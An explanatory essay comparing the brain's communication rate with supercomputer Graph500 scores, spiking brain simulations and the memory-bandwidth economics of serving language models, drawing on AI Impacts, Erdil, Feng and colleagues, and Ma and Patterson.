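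### The Graph500 benchmark

In computing, a graph is a set of points, called vertices, joined by links, called edges. People and their friendships form a graph, and so do neurons and their synapses. The Graph500 list ranks supercomputers by traversed edges per second (TEPS), or how fast they follow the links in a large random graph.

Supporters of the Graph500 benchmark wanted a rival to the TOP500 list, which ranks supercomputers by their speed at 64-bit arithmetic. John Gustafson, then a director at Intel Labs, said vendors had made this arithmetic so fast that it was "almost completely irrelevant" to predicting performance across the full range of applications. He thought vendors would work harder on communication if they had a benchmark to win.

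The machine generates a list of edges, builds a graph from it, and picks 64 starting vertices at random. From each one it runs a breadth-first search, finding all the neighbours of the starting vertex, then all of their neighbours, and so on until it has reached every vertex it can. For each vertex, it records a "parent", the vertex from which the search arrived. SPEC's *854.graph500 s*, the documentation for a related benchmark, lists the checks on the result, including that the parents form a tree with one root and that the search visited each vertex only once. The score is the number of edges in the graph divided by the time the search took.

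The search involves almost no arithmetic. Most of a vertex's neighbours are in other processors' memory, and the machine can't determine which ones it will need until the search gets there. It therefore spends its time fetching data from scattered addresses and passing messages.

### The brain's score

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) estimates what the brain would score. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, treated neurons as vertices and synapses as edges, and counted an edge as traversed whenever a spike crossed a synapse:

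TEPS = number of synapses × spikes per second at each synapse

If the brain has 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses and each carries 0.1 to 2 spikes a second, it communicates at 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ traversed edges per second (TEPS). The range includes the 10¹⁴ signals a second that Byrnes and Cannell roughly agree on.

One reason to measure the brain this way is that spikes are much easier to count than operations. Nobody knows how the brain represents its calculations, but spikes seem to carry most of its long-distance communication. AI Impacts also suspects that communication is the brain's bottleneck. It estimates that the brain uses at least 10% of its energy to send signals along axons, the fibres that carry spikes away from a neuron, and argues that the brain would have evolved to use that energy elsewhere if communication were not valuable. This argument is reasonable for brains but weaker for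 computers, and AI Impacts accepts that a different architecture might have a different bottleneck.

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* converts the estimate of the brain's TEPS into processing power. Eight supercomputers traversed a median of 1.9 billion edges a second for every trillion FLOP/s (the mean was 1.7 billion). At the median ratio, a machine that matched the brain's TEPS would have 0.9 to 33.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which is 9 to 337 times Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

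The conversion assumes that the brain has the same ratio of communication to arithmetic as a supercomputer. AI Impacts had not investigated this assumption, and it is probably wrong. The median supercomputer did about 530 FLOP for each edge it traversed, while Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike that crosses a synapse. By these figures, the supercomputers had 5 to 500 times as much arithmetic for each edge as the brain needs for each such spike. The conversion is better read as an estimate of how much arithmetic a buyer would get along with enough communication.

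### The records of 2025

When AI Impacts estimated the brain's range, the highest Graph500 score was just above the bottom of that range, and by late 2025 the record was near the top.

| Machine | List | Processors | Trillion TEPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia | November 2014 | 98,304 nodes | 23.8 |
| Frontier | June 2025 | 9,248 nodes | 29.7 |
| Nvidia Eos | June 2025 | 416 nodes (3,328 H100s) | 39.1 |
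| CoreWeave cluster in Dallas | June 2025 | 512 nodes (4,096 H100s) | 126.8 |
| Fugaku | June 2025 | 152,064 nodes | 204.1 |
| CoreWeave cluster in Dallas | November 2025 | 8,192 H100s | 410 |
| Human brain (AI Impacts' estimate) | | | 18 to 640 |

The June figures come from Graph500 and the November record from NVIDIA, which used a commercial cluster of just over 1,000 nodes (the separate computers that make up a supercomputer). RIKEN's *Results of the World Supercomputer Rankings for “Fugaku” (November 2025)* (2025) confirms that Fugaku, the Japanese supercomputer that led the June list, had dropped to second place.

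The record works out to 50 billion TEPS per H100, so about 2,000 H100s would match 10¹⁴ spikes a second. Storing the network would take 7,500 H100s, at six bytes for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, which is enough for a weight and the address of the receiving neuron. By this measure too, a cluster would run out of memory capacity before it ran out of communication capacity.

Much of the improvement came from software. Eos and the Dallas cluster use the same kind of chip, but Eos reached only 12 billion TEPS per GPU with a standard graph library. To set the record, NVIDIA wrote a new program that lets GPUs send messages to one another directly, without going through CPUs. A message carries an instruction to the GPU that holds the relevant data, so the data can stay where it is. The program also combines small messages into larger ones.

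#### Has arithmetic outrun communication?

For 64-bit arithmetic, the ratio of FLOP/s to TEPS has changed less than the history of machine balance might suggest. TOP500 (2026) lists Fugaku at 442 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or about 2,200 FLOP per edge traversed, and Eos at 121.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or about 3,100 FLOP per edge. But if the H100s in Dallas do 64-bit arithmetic as fast as those in Eos, the record run comes to about 730 FLOP per edge, not much more than the 530 of a decade earlier.

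At 8-bit precision, the same H100s peak at about 40,000 operations per edge. As with memory bandwidth, most of the apparent shift comes from circuits for short numbers that chipmakers have added for AI. Those circuits neither speed up nor slow down a program that follows links.

The cost of communication has fallen much more slowly than AI Impacts expected. In 2015 it put the price of a billion TEPS at $0.26 an hour, so matching the brain would have cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. It guessed that TEPS per dollar would grow tenfold every four years, bringing the cost of matching the brain under $100 an hour in seven to fourteen years. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, the Dallas cluster provides a billion TEPS for about 4 cents an hour. The price has therefore improved sixfold in ten and a half years, while the forecast implied about 400-fold, and matching the brain would still cost between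 $700 and $26,000 an hour. A rental price includes the owner's profit, and the largest clusters are unlikely to be the cheapest source of TEPS, but neither seems likely to account for the 60-fold shortfall.

### Why a spike is harder than an edge

The comparison depends mainly on the assumption that a spike crossing a synapse is equivalent to one traversed edge. A spike might carry more information than a traversal, for example in its exact timing. One AI Impacts researcher expected this to matter by less than a factor of two, because information grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible times.

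A more serious problem is that the leading programs don't examine most of the edges counted in their scores. Once a search has reached a large share of the graph, a program can save time by working backwards. It checks the neighbours of each unreached vertex until it finds one that the search has already visited. That neighbour becomes the vertex's parent, and the program can skip the vertex's remaining edges. The skipped edges still count, because the score is the number of edges in the graph divided by the time taken.

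In the June 2025 table, a single Chinese server with ordinary Intel processors scored 1.8 trillion TEPS on a small graph of about a billion edges. Such a server can read roughly 300 GB/s from memory, which is little more than one bit per edge counted in the score, so it can't have read every edge. The Dallas cluster must also have skipped or combined most of its edges, because an H100's network link carries about 50 GB/s, or one byte for each edge in that GPU's share of the score, and identifying one of the graph's 2.2 trillion vertices takes five bytes.

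A brain simulator can't use this shortcut. A search has to find only one parent for each vertex, but a simulator has to add up all the spikes a neuron receives, because ten together may make the neuron fire when one would not. Graph500 scores therefore overstate how fast a machine could deliver spikes, perhaps by a lot.

A graph search can also collect far more messages before sending them than a brain simulation can. NVIDIA's graph had 35 trillion edges, and each search took less than a tenth of a second. In a random graph like this, a search reaches nearly everything in fewer than ten rounds, so each round covers trillions of edges on average. A brain simulator usually advances the network by about a tenth of a millisecond at a time. If every synapse receives one spike a second, only about 10 billion spikes cross synapses in each step, and the simulator has to process them before it can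 calculate many of the next ones.

Other differences matter less or should make the brain easier to simulate. The brain has five to nine times as many synapses as NVIDIA's graph had edges, and several thousand edges per vertex compared with 32. But AI Impacts expects the difficulty of a traversal to rise only with the logarithm of the number of edges, which would add less than 10% here. The brain also has many short, local connections, which should be easier to handle than the benchmark's random edges because both ends can be on the same processor.

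### Simulating spikes on supercomputers

Brain simulations have to deliver spikes, so their communication can be compared with the brain's without converting spikes into another unit. Early simulations, several of which *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) reviews, ran hundreds of times slower than the brain. IBM's C2 program simulated a network the size of a cat's visual cortex, with 1.6 billion neurons, on a supercomputer with 147,456 processors and 144 TB of memory. When neurons fired once per second on average, it ran 643 times slower than real time, and the slowdown grew in proportion to the firing rate. IBM reported 8.87 trillion synapses (*Digital Twin Brain* prints a tenth of this, apparently by mistake), so the machine delivered about 14 billion spikes a second, less than a thousandth of the lowest estimate for a human brain.

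NEST, a simulator that many neuroscientists use, had similar trouble with smaller networks. In 2012, a run with 20 million neurons, firing 6.9 times a second on average, took just under 4 minutes for each second of simulated time on JUGENE, a German machine with 73,728 nodes. A run with 64 million neurons on Japan's K computer took just under 10 minutes. In 2013, a Japanese and German team used all 82,944 of the K computer's processors to simulate 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses, and each second of simulated time took 40 minutes.

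The K computer allows a direct comparison between spikes and TEPS. Even if every neuron in the 2013 simulation fired ten times a second, which is probably too high, the machine delivered only 43 billion spikes a second. Two years later it scored 38.6 trillion TEPS on the Graph500, about 900 times as many. Some of the difference must come from software, since the Graph500 program was highly tuned and the NEST simulation was a more complicated task. But if the same factor applied to the Dallas cluster, that cluster would run a human-sized network about 40 to 1,400 times slower than real time, even though its TEPS score is within the brain's range.

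Since then, researchers have reached the human brain's number of neurons.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEST on the K computer (2013) | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | 6,000 | 82,944 |
| Lu and colleagues' Digital Brain (2024) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 560 | 14,012 GPUs |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku (2025) | 9 million | 26 billion | 2,900 | 145,728 nodes |
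| CerebroSim on LineShine (2026) | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 1,160 | 18,432 nodes |

The mouse simulation is far smaller than the others because its neurons are much more detailed. The human-sized ones use "point neurons", which have no internal structure and take only a few operations to update. Even with the detailed neurons, the mouse simulation ran at an estimated 7.31 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, under 2% of Fugaku's TOP500 speed.

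GPUs have been slower to take over in brain simulation than in AI. Lu and colleagues needed a two-level routing scheme to reduce the traffic between their GPUs. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) argues that no GPU software for point neurons had yet scaled to entire clusters while meeting neuroscientists' requirements for accuracy.

### What happens in one step

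*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of what limits these simulations. The team used LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer that ranked first on the TOP500 in June 2026, and based the network's large-scale wiring on brain scans. Their program sustained 24.44 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 1.1% of the peak speed of the nodes it ran on.

Each simulation step has three parts. First, the processors update the voltage of every neuron, which is easy because the data is stored in order in memory. Next, they send any spikes to the processors that hold the receiving neurons. Each receiving processor then looks up which of its neurons a spike should reach and adds the strength of each synapse to the target neuron's input.

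#### Messages that are too small

Feng and colleagues divided the network among 294,912 processes (separate copies of the program), each with about 290,000 neurons. If a neuron fires once a second and a step represents a tenth of a millisecond, only about 29 of a process's neurons fire in each step. But their targets are scattered across the machine, so the average process had to send its spikes to about 19,000 others, in messages of 357 bytes.

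Each network message carries a fixed overhead, such as its address and the work of preparing and receiving it, so a link typically gets near its full speed only with messages of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes. Feng and colleagues calculate that 357-byte messages would use about 4.4% of the available bandwidth.

Message overhead would limit communication even though raw bandwidth is sufficient. If each of the 10¹⁴ synapses received one spike a second, and the program sent every spike separately to each target using 8 bytes each time, each node would have to send 43 GB/s. A LineShine node can send 200 GB/s. But in a typical step, a process would have fewer than two spikes for each of its 19,000 destinations, so the links would spend nearly all their time on overhead.

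The program can make the messages larger by sending all of a process's spikes to every destination and letting the receivers discard the ones they don't need. To keep up with a real brain, each process would then have to send 357 bytes to each of 19,000 destinations 10,000 times a second. For a node with 16 processes, that is about 1,100 GB/s, more than five times what its links can carry even at full efficiency.

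Feng and colleagues avoided much of the problem by passing messages through intermediate nodes. Each node combines everything going in the same direction into one large packet, which the next node sorts again. They also made use of the time signals take to travel along axons. The average delay in their model was 76 steps, so most spikes could wait for a fuller packet or travel while the processors did other work. This made the whole program 59% to 262% faster than it was with the standard method, which sends every process many spikes it doesn't need.

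Those delays also make latency less of an obstacle to running the simulation at human speed. At a tenth of a millisecond per step, 76 steps take 7.6 milliseconds. A message between LineShine nodes takes about one microsecond per hop, so it could make thousands of hops in that time. But a few connections have a delay of only one step, so their spikes have to be sent immediately. Latency would matter much more if the simulated brain had to think a hundred times faster than a person.

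#### Memory that is too scattered

With most communication overlapped with other work, the slowest remaining part was delivering spikes within each node. The program stores each sending neuron's synapses together, so it can read them sequentially. But the receiving neurons are scattered through memory, and the processor does little more than a single addition for each one. Feng and colleagues describe this work as "primarily memory-bound".

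The roofline formula gives a similar answer. Delivering spikes is much the same calculation as multiplying a vector by a sparse matrix, which can have an intensity as low as 0.17 operations per byte. A LineShine node has a peak of 120.6 trillion FLOP/s and can read about 8 TB/s from its fastest memory. At that intensity it could do about 1.4 trillion FLOP/s, and Feng and colleagues measured 1.3 trillion. The match is partly luck, since the program also does other work and they don't report how much of the bandwidth it used. But it suggests that a simulation can run at 1% of peak even on a machine with very good memory, because it does so little arithmetic per byte.

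Parallel processing makes delivery even harder, because if two processor cores add to the same neuron's input at the same moment, one addition can overwrite the other. Programmers usually prevent this by making the cores take turns, which wastes time. Feng and colleagues instead assigned each neuron to one core and had every core search all the incoming spikes for those meant for its own neurons.

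The network also needed a lot of memory. The whole-brain version needed at least 4,608 nodes, which together have 2,650 TB, or about 26 bytes per synapse. Most of this is ordinary memory, which is much slower than high-bandwidth memory.

#### Synapses made to order

Feng and colleagues avoided storing synapses. The brain scans show only roughly how strongly regions connect to each other, so the program chooses the individual synapses at random. A computer's random numbers come from a formula, and the same starting number always produces the same sequence. The program can therefore discard a neuron's synapses and regenerate them whenever the neuron fires. In a test on 144 nodes, this cut memory use to 21.8% of the original and had a negligible effect on running time.

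This bears on the argument between Byrnes and Cannell about whether a compact network must be slow. Saving memory did require extra arithmetic here, as Cannell would expect, but the arithmetic added almost no time because the processors had so much spare capacity.

The method works only because the synapses contain no knowledge. Synapse strengths in a real brain depend on what that brain has learned, and no short formula will reproduce them. The simulated synapses also never change. If they could learn, the program would have to store each one and often write back a new value after reading it, which would increase both the memory requirement and the traffic.

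### How fast could a simulated brain run?

Feng and colleagues report that the main part of their run took about 2,900 seconds, but not how much brain time it covered, so we can't calculate how much slower than real time it ran. In their tests on different numbers of nodes, going from 4,608 to 18,432 made the whole-brain simulation about 3.8 times as fast, close to the ideal of four, so communication was evidently not yet limiting its speed.

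A network half the size began to reach a limit sooner. Doubling the nodes from 9,216 to 18,432 made it only about 1.5 times as fast, because each node had less calculation to do and could no longer overlap all of its communication with it. Adding nodes speeds up a simulated brain only until the links between them become the bottleneck, and this half-brain had begun to reach that point. A supercomputer with much faster processors and the same links would reach it with fewer nodes.

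These results support Cannell's view that a network wired like the brain uses conventional hardware very badly. They also make the claim about interconnect bandwidth more specific, because LineShine's links could carry the necessary data in bulk but are inefficient at carrying it as billions of separate spikes. NVIDIA and Feng et al. both made large gains by grouping messages, without new hardware. Engineers designing a machine for this job might do better to reduce the overhead of small messages, as builders of brain-like neuromorphic machines have done, than to add more bandwidth of the present kind.

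For AGI, the results are closer to a worst case than a forecast. The simulators have to deliver every spike to the same neurons as the brain they model, because neuroscientists want to study that brain. Someone building an AGI can choose a network that suits the machine. The network could send a few large blocks of numbers instead of many single spikes, keep the parts that exchange the most data on the same chip, or, as Byrnes proposes, treat a group of 100 neurons as one unit.

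The simulations would be a much better guide to the hardware AGI needs if human-level ability required wiring as fine and irregular as the brain's. None of the simulated networks has displayed any intelligence, so they don't show whether it does. If such wiring is necessary, the machines of 2026 have enough memory to hold such a network and enough raw bandwidth to run it at roughly human speed, but a single mind would occupy thousands of nodes and leave about 99% of their arithmetic capacity idle.

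## What running language models shows about memory bandwidth

Unlike the simulated brains, language models already do a good deal of intellectual work, and companies run them on the same accelerators that the dispute is about. Engineers can therefore count the bytes a working system fetches from memory for each word it generates, without guessing the computing equivalent of a synapse. The count depends on how many people the machine is serving, and model designers have repeatedly reduced it to suit the chips they had.

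### Reading in parallel, writing in sequence

A language model handles a request in two phases, prefill and decode. During prefill it reads the prompt, and every weight the machine fetches serves all the prompt's tokens at once. During decode it writes its answer one token at a time, and the machine has to fetch the active weights again for each token. According to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026), arithmetic often limits prefill and memory limits decode. The two phases are so different that operators often run them on separate servers.

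The model also has to use the earlier text. In each layer, a step called attention compares the current token with every earlier one and draws information from those that seem relevant. Each earlier token has a key, a list of numbers used to measure its relevance, and a value, a list that holds the information to pass on. These don't change as the text grows, so the machine computes them once and stores them in the key-value cache, which saves it from processing the whole text again for every new token. But it still has to read the cache for each new token, and the cache grows with the text.

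*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) gives cache sizes of 327 KB per token for Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 KB per token for Llama-3.1 405B, both conventional models. A text of 10,000 tokens, about the length of a long magazine article, therefore takes up 3.3 GB in Qwen's cache.

### Three hundred requests per fetch

A model with 70 billion one-byte weights must read all of them from memory to generate each token for a single user. An Nvidia H100 can read 3.35 TB/s, so this takes 21 milliseconds and limits the user to 48 tokens a second. Each token also takes about 140 billion operations. The chip can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 8-bit precision, enough for 14,000 tokens a second. With one user, its arithmetic units are therefore in use only 0.3% of the time.

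Batching puts the idle units to work. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, describes the simplest case, with short texts and one chip, by applying the roofline idea to a batch of b requests:

time per token = max(bytes of weights ÷ memory bandwidth, 2 × number of weights × b ÷ FLOP/s)

The first term doesn't depend on b, so an operator can add requests without slowing anyone down until the two terms are equal, which happens at about 300 requests on the H100. Beyond that point, adding requests slows everyone's answers and no longer lowers the cost per token.

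One H100 could not serve 300 people this way, because the weights leave only 10 GB of its memory free. At Qwen's rate, that is enough cache for about 30,000 tokens, or 100 per user. Eight H100s sharing one copy of the weights would have room for about 5,800 tokens per user. They would still need 300 requests, because adding GPUs increases bandwidth and arithmetic in the same proportion. *FengHuang* (2025) reports that large serving systems keep the memory for weights to a minimum and reserve most of the rest for the cache. An operator can therefore make up for low bandwidth only with plenty of memory capacity.

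The table repeats the calculation for Rubin, using the specifications that Nvidia now publishes.

| 70 billion weights, one byte each | H100 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second for one user, limited by bandwidth | 48 | 274 |
| Tokens per second if only arithmetic mattered | 14,000 | 125,000 |
| Requests needed to use all the arithmetic | 299 | 456 |
| Memory left for the cache | 10 GB | 218 GB |
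| Tokens of cache for each request in a full batch | 100 | 1,460 |

A single user gets answers almost six times as fast on Rubin, but even more of the chip's arithmetic capacity sits idle. Storing the weights in 4 bits doubles the speed of both arithmetic and reading weights from memory, so the chip still needs 456 simultaneous requests to keep its arithmetic units fully busy.

#### A sparse model needs a bigger crowd

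Many current models are mixtures of experts, which changes these figures a great deal. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion weights that uses 49 billion of them for each token. The technical summary *DeepSeek V4* lists 384 experts in each layer, and the model sends each token to six of them. DeepSeek stores the experts at 4 bits and most other weights at 8. Based on the layer dimensions, the whole model should take up about 800 GB, and generating one token for one user should require reading about 37 GB. Four Rubins could hold the model, and their combined bandwidth would allow about 2,000 tokens a second.

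Now suppose 64 people use it at once. Their tokens mostly need different experts. If the model chooses experts at random, Erdil's formula gives the share of experts that at least one request needs as 1 − (1 − 6/384)⁶⁴, or 63%. The machine reads about 41 times as many expert weights as for one user to write 64 times as many tokens, so sharing saves very little. At 256 requests, nearly every expert is in use. Four Rubins would then take about 10 milliseconds to read the weights, and each user's limit would fall from 2,000 tokens a second to about 100.

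Even then, each expert would process only four requests. Using all of Rubin's 4-bit arithmetic would take about 456 requests per expert, or 29,000 overall, spread over far more than four chips. Large providers do operate at roughly this scale. A commenter on an earlier post by Erdil quoted the research firm SemiAnalysis, which reported in 2023 that OpenAI regularly batched more than 4,000 requests, giving each expert about 500. Sparse experts greatly reduce the traffic for a single user, but an operator needs far more users to keep the arithmetic units busy.

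#### Nobody shares a cache

Batching helps with weights because every request uses the same ones. But each user's cache describes that user's own text, so a batch of 100 requests means reading 100 caches, although requests that begin with the same instructions can share that part. Each number in an ordinary cache is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, like a weight in vector-matrix multiplication, and adding users does not improve this.

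With long texts, the users' caches can together outgrow the model's weights. Erdil's example is Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion weights, or about 244 GB at 16 bits. Its cache takes 360 KB per token, so with 100,000 tokens of text the machine reads 36 GB of cache for every token it writes. With more than about seven users at that length, it spends more time reading caches than weights. At $2 an hour for an H100, reading the cache alone costs $6.06 per million tokens written, and sharing the weights among more users doesn't reduce that.

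### Erdil's argument about economies of scale

In 2023, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, published *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference*. It describes a hypothetical model with 1.6 trillion one-byte weights, all of which are used for every token. Storing the weights alone takes 20 H100s. If each chip stores a twentieth of every layer, the arithmetic for one token takes 0.05 milliseconds and reading the weights takes 27 milliseconds, so the chips use about 0.2% of their arithmetic capacity. Serving 100 users at once might raise that to 20%.

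Erdil used a generous figure for the chip's arithmetic speed and put the imbalance at about 1,000 to one. An individual who wanted to run such a model at a reasonable speed might therefore pay a thousand times as much as a customer of a large provider. If each customer uses the service for ten minutes a day, a provider needs 144,000 customers to have 1,000 connected at any moment. It might need close to a million to allow for quiet hours. That is far fewer than a search engine has, but more than a hobbyist could attract. Erdil thought the extent to which a few companies dominate the market might depend on whether engineers could remove the imbalance cheaply.

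The number of customers needed to fill a batch depends on how they use the model. If each had an AI system working day and night, 1,000 would be enough. A single customer could fill a batch by having the model explore many approaches to a problem at once, and one commenter on the post mentioned such searches as a way to use spare arithmetic capacity. So large providers have the greatest advantage when running a single train of thought, and a smaller one for work that a customer can divide among many copies of the model.

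Erdil also thought that the H100 and the brain have similar processing power, but that the brain's synapses would take up about 100 TB, compared with the chip's 80 GB of memory. The brain also produces human intelligence at a reasonable speed with a batch size of one, since each person's synapses are used only by that person. Erdil took this as a sign that the brain does not have the same imbalance.

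The brain is good evidence that a machine with proportions very different from a GPU's can run a mind efficiently, but much weaker evidence that a mind needs those proportions. The brain has idle parts too. A typical synapse carries a signal only once every 1 to 10 seconds, so most of the brain's huge memory is idle at any moment, whereas in a GPU the arithmetic units are the idle part. Each brain serves only one person, so evolution could not favor a design that depends on batching work from many people.

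### Why more bandwidth buys so little speed

Erdil's 2025 paper is about how much speed an operator can gain by splitting a model's weights among more chips. The chips have to exchange partial results several times in every layer, and each exchange has a fixed delay, however small the message. Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models*, a summary of the work, puts this delay at 30 microseconds for eight H100s using a common protocol.

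A simplified version of Erdil's model, for N chips and a batch small enough that arithmetic isn't the limit, is:

time per token = layers × exchanges per layer × 2t(√N − 1) + bytes of weights ÷ (N × memory bandwidth)

Here t is the delay for one hop between chips, about a microsecond, and there are usually four exchanges per layer. Adding chips shrinks the second term but increases the first. At some point another chip makes the model slower, even for a customer who doesn't care about cost. For a large model, the shortest possible time is approximately:

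3 × (layers × exchanges per layer × t)^(2/3) × (bytes of weights ÷ memory bandwidth)^(1/3)

Doubling memory bandwidth therefore makes the model only 26% faster, whereas halving the delay between chips makes it 59% faster. For Llama 3 70B at 16 bits, the formula gives a maximum of 234 tokens a second on 26 H100s. For GPT-4, it gives 56 tokens a second on 173 chips, if a leaked description of that model is right.

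The formula omits many things, but it fits the available measurements fairly well. It implies that a dense model's speed is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of its size. In 2024 the fastest provider using Nvidia hardware served Llama 3 8B at about 400 tokens a second. From that speed, the formula predicts 135 for the 70B model, which the same provider served at about 150. Chips that keep the weights in on-chip memory had 24 times the H100's bandwidth but ran only two to three times as fast, which is close to the cube root of 24.

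Erdil's fuller model adds the time to start each program on the GPU, bandwidth limits on the links between GPUs, and more realistic delays. In this model, Llama 3 70B with 8-bit weights reaches a maximum speed per user of 105 tokens a second on V100s, 132 on A100s and 152 on H100s. That is a 45% increase over generations in which memory bandwidth rose 3.7-fold and 16-bit arithmetic speed rose eightfold. Newer chips improved cost far more than maximum speed, because an operator needed fewer of them to reach the same speed.

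The same delays would affect the four Rubins running DeepSeek-V4-Pro for one person. With Erdil's figures for the H100, exchanges and program starts across the model's 61 layers would take about 2.6 milliseconds per token, compared with 0.5 milliseconds for reading the weights. The limit would drop from 2,000 tokens a second to about 320, and doubling the memory bandwidth would raise that by less than a tenth. Rubin's delays may be shorter, but they would have to be about five times shorter for memory bandwidth to matter as much as they do.

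#### Speed against cost

A provider that wants speed has to use smaller batches, because a larger batch makes every message between chips longer. Erdil calculates a sensible compromise for Llama 3 70B at 16 bits: 13 H100s, 136 requests, 83 tokens a second for each user and $0.70 per million tokens. If the arithmetic units were never idle, a million tokens would cost about $0.11. Erdil expects the chips to use at least half of their arithmetic capacity during prefill, which would make an input token about a third as expensive as an output token. OpenAI's 2024 prices for GPT-4o had about that ratio.

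Erdil's model also predicts when extra memory capacity helps. An H100 takes 24 milliseconds to read its whole memory (its sweep time), so it can't read all of it for each token if it generates more than 41 tokens a second. Above that speed, extra memory would be useless for a dense model with short texts. A sparse model with few users could still use it, because most of the model's experts take up memory without being read for each token. For such a model, the sweep time of current accelerators is too short, as the comparison with a brain-sized network also suggested.

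### Ma and Patterson's diagnosis

Xiaoyu Ma and David Patterson work at Google, and Patterson helped create the roofline model. They call running language models "a crisis" for hardware, and argue that a large chip with very fast arithmetic, many stacks of high-bandwidth memory and links built for bandwidth is poorly suited to decode. Nearly all the recent trends in language models that they review put more pressure on memory. Mixtures of experts have more weights to store, reasoning models write long chains of thought before answering, and long documents enlarge the cache. Diffusion, which produces all of its output at once and then refines it, is the only trend they list that mainly needs more arithmetic.

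Memory has become harder to improve. Ma and Patterson report that Nvidia's 64-bit arithmetic became 80 times faster between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth grew 17-fold. Shorter number formats can't explain this gap, because the arithmetic was 64-bit throughout. The price of high-bandwidth memory rose by 35% between 2023 and 2025, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth. Ordinary memory roughly halved in price by both measures between 2022 and 2025, before shortages drove up all memory prices in 2026. Quadrupling the capacity of a memory chip used to take three to six years, but the latest quadrupling will take more than ten.

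They agree with Erdil that delay in the links between chips matters more than bandwidth during decode. Engineers designed these links for training, which sends large messages and can tolerate delay, but decode sends small messages often. Their proposals include networks with fewer hops between chips, switches that add up results while passing them on, and arithmetic units placed near the network connection. A more radical proposal is to let a chip use an earlier result or made-up data when a message is late, if the model's answers remain good enough.

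#### Stacks of flash memory

The proposal most relevant to human-level AGI is high-bandwidth flash, which SanDisk first suggested. It stacks chips of flash memory, the kind used in solid-state drives, the way manufacturers now stack DRAM. The sweep times in this table come from dividing Ma and Patterson's figures.

| | HBM4 stack | High-bandwidth flash stack |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 48 GB | 512 GB |
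| Read bandwidth | 1,638 GB/s | 1,638 GB/s |
| Sweep time | 29 milliseconds | 313 milliseconds |
| Smallest read | 32 bytes | 4,096 bytes |
| Delay before data arrives | 10 to 100 nanoseconds | thousands of nanoseconds |
| Power | 40 watts | under 80 watts |

An accelerator with eight of these stacks could store 4 TB, so about 25 such accelerators would hold a network of 10¹⁴ one-byte synapses, compared with about 350 Rubins. The 25 accelerators would have roughly three times the bandwidth needed to fetch 10¹⁴ single bytes a second, not counting any bandwidth wasted because of the large minimum read. If Cannell is right that a mind needs that much storage, these accelerators would match its needs much better than today's chips do.

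But flash wears out when a machine rewrites it often. Ma and Patterson would use it for weights, which stay fixed while a model runs, and for reference material such as stored web pages. They would keep the cache in DRAM. An AGI that adjusted its weights as it learned, as Byrnes expects, would need DRAM for any weights it changed regularly.

Two other proposals bring arithmetic closer to memory. Processing-in-memory puts small processors on the memory chips and gives five to ten times the usual bandwidth per watt. But the programmer has to cut the model into pieces of 32 to 64 MB that rarely need to communicate, and in Ma and Patterson's experience, this is too hard for large models. They prefer processing-near-memory, which puts the processors on separate chips close by. It gives only two to five times the usual bandwidth per watt but can handle pieces about 1,000 times larger. One version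 stacks memory and logic vertically, which makes cooling harder, but a chip built for decode could reduce the heat by running its arithmetic units slowly.

These are research proposals, and the figures for flash are rough estimates. Ma and Patterson also wrote that nobody had yet designed a GPU or TPU solely to run language models. Google seems to share part of their diagnosis, since its TPU 8i has a higher ratio of bandwidth to arithmetic.

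### How software has adapted

Model designers already reduce memory traffic on existing chips, most simply by storing each weight in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the traffic fourfold, but the gain in speed is smaller because the delays between chips remain. In Erdil's calculations for Llama 3 70B, the speed at the best compromise between speed and cost rises by a factor of about 1.5, from 83 tokens a second to 122, while the cost per million tokens falls from $0.70 to $0.23.

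Sparse experts save more bandwidth. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses one weight in 33 for each token, so a machine serving one user reads far less than it would for a dense model of the same size. V4-Pro has nine times as many weights as GPT-3 but reads only about a ninth as many bytes for each token, if GPT-3 uses 16-bit weights. The machine must still store all the experts, so the method doesn't reduce the memory capacity needed.

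#### Smaller caches

The original form of attention has many "heads", each for a different kind of relevance, and stores a separate key and value for each head. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one key and value. According to Erdil, each group had 4 to 12 heads in leading open models of the time, which made the cache smaller by the same factor. Even so, Erdil found that reading the cache always limited these models on long texts.

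DeepSeek took a different approach with multi-head latent attention, which compresses the keys and values of all the heads into one short list of numbers. This reduces the cache of DeepSeek-V3 to 70 KB per token, about a fifth of Qwen's and a seventh of Llama's. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that the model performs about as well as one with standard attention. *Hardware-Centric Analysis of DeepSeek's Multi-Head Latent Attention* (2025) describes the method as trading more computation for less memory access. Each attention head processes 512 numbers per earlier token instead of 128.

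In DeepSeek-V3, 128 attention heads all use the same short list of cached numbers, so the chip does about 256 operations for each byte of cache at 16 bits, compared with one in standard attention. An H100 can do 295 operations at 16 bits in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. A change to the algorithm has therefore brought the part of the work with the worst ratio to within about 15% of the chip's own ratio. Erdil finds that once the text is longer than about 10,000 tokens, such models are often limited by arithmetic before bandwidth.

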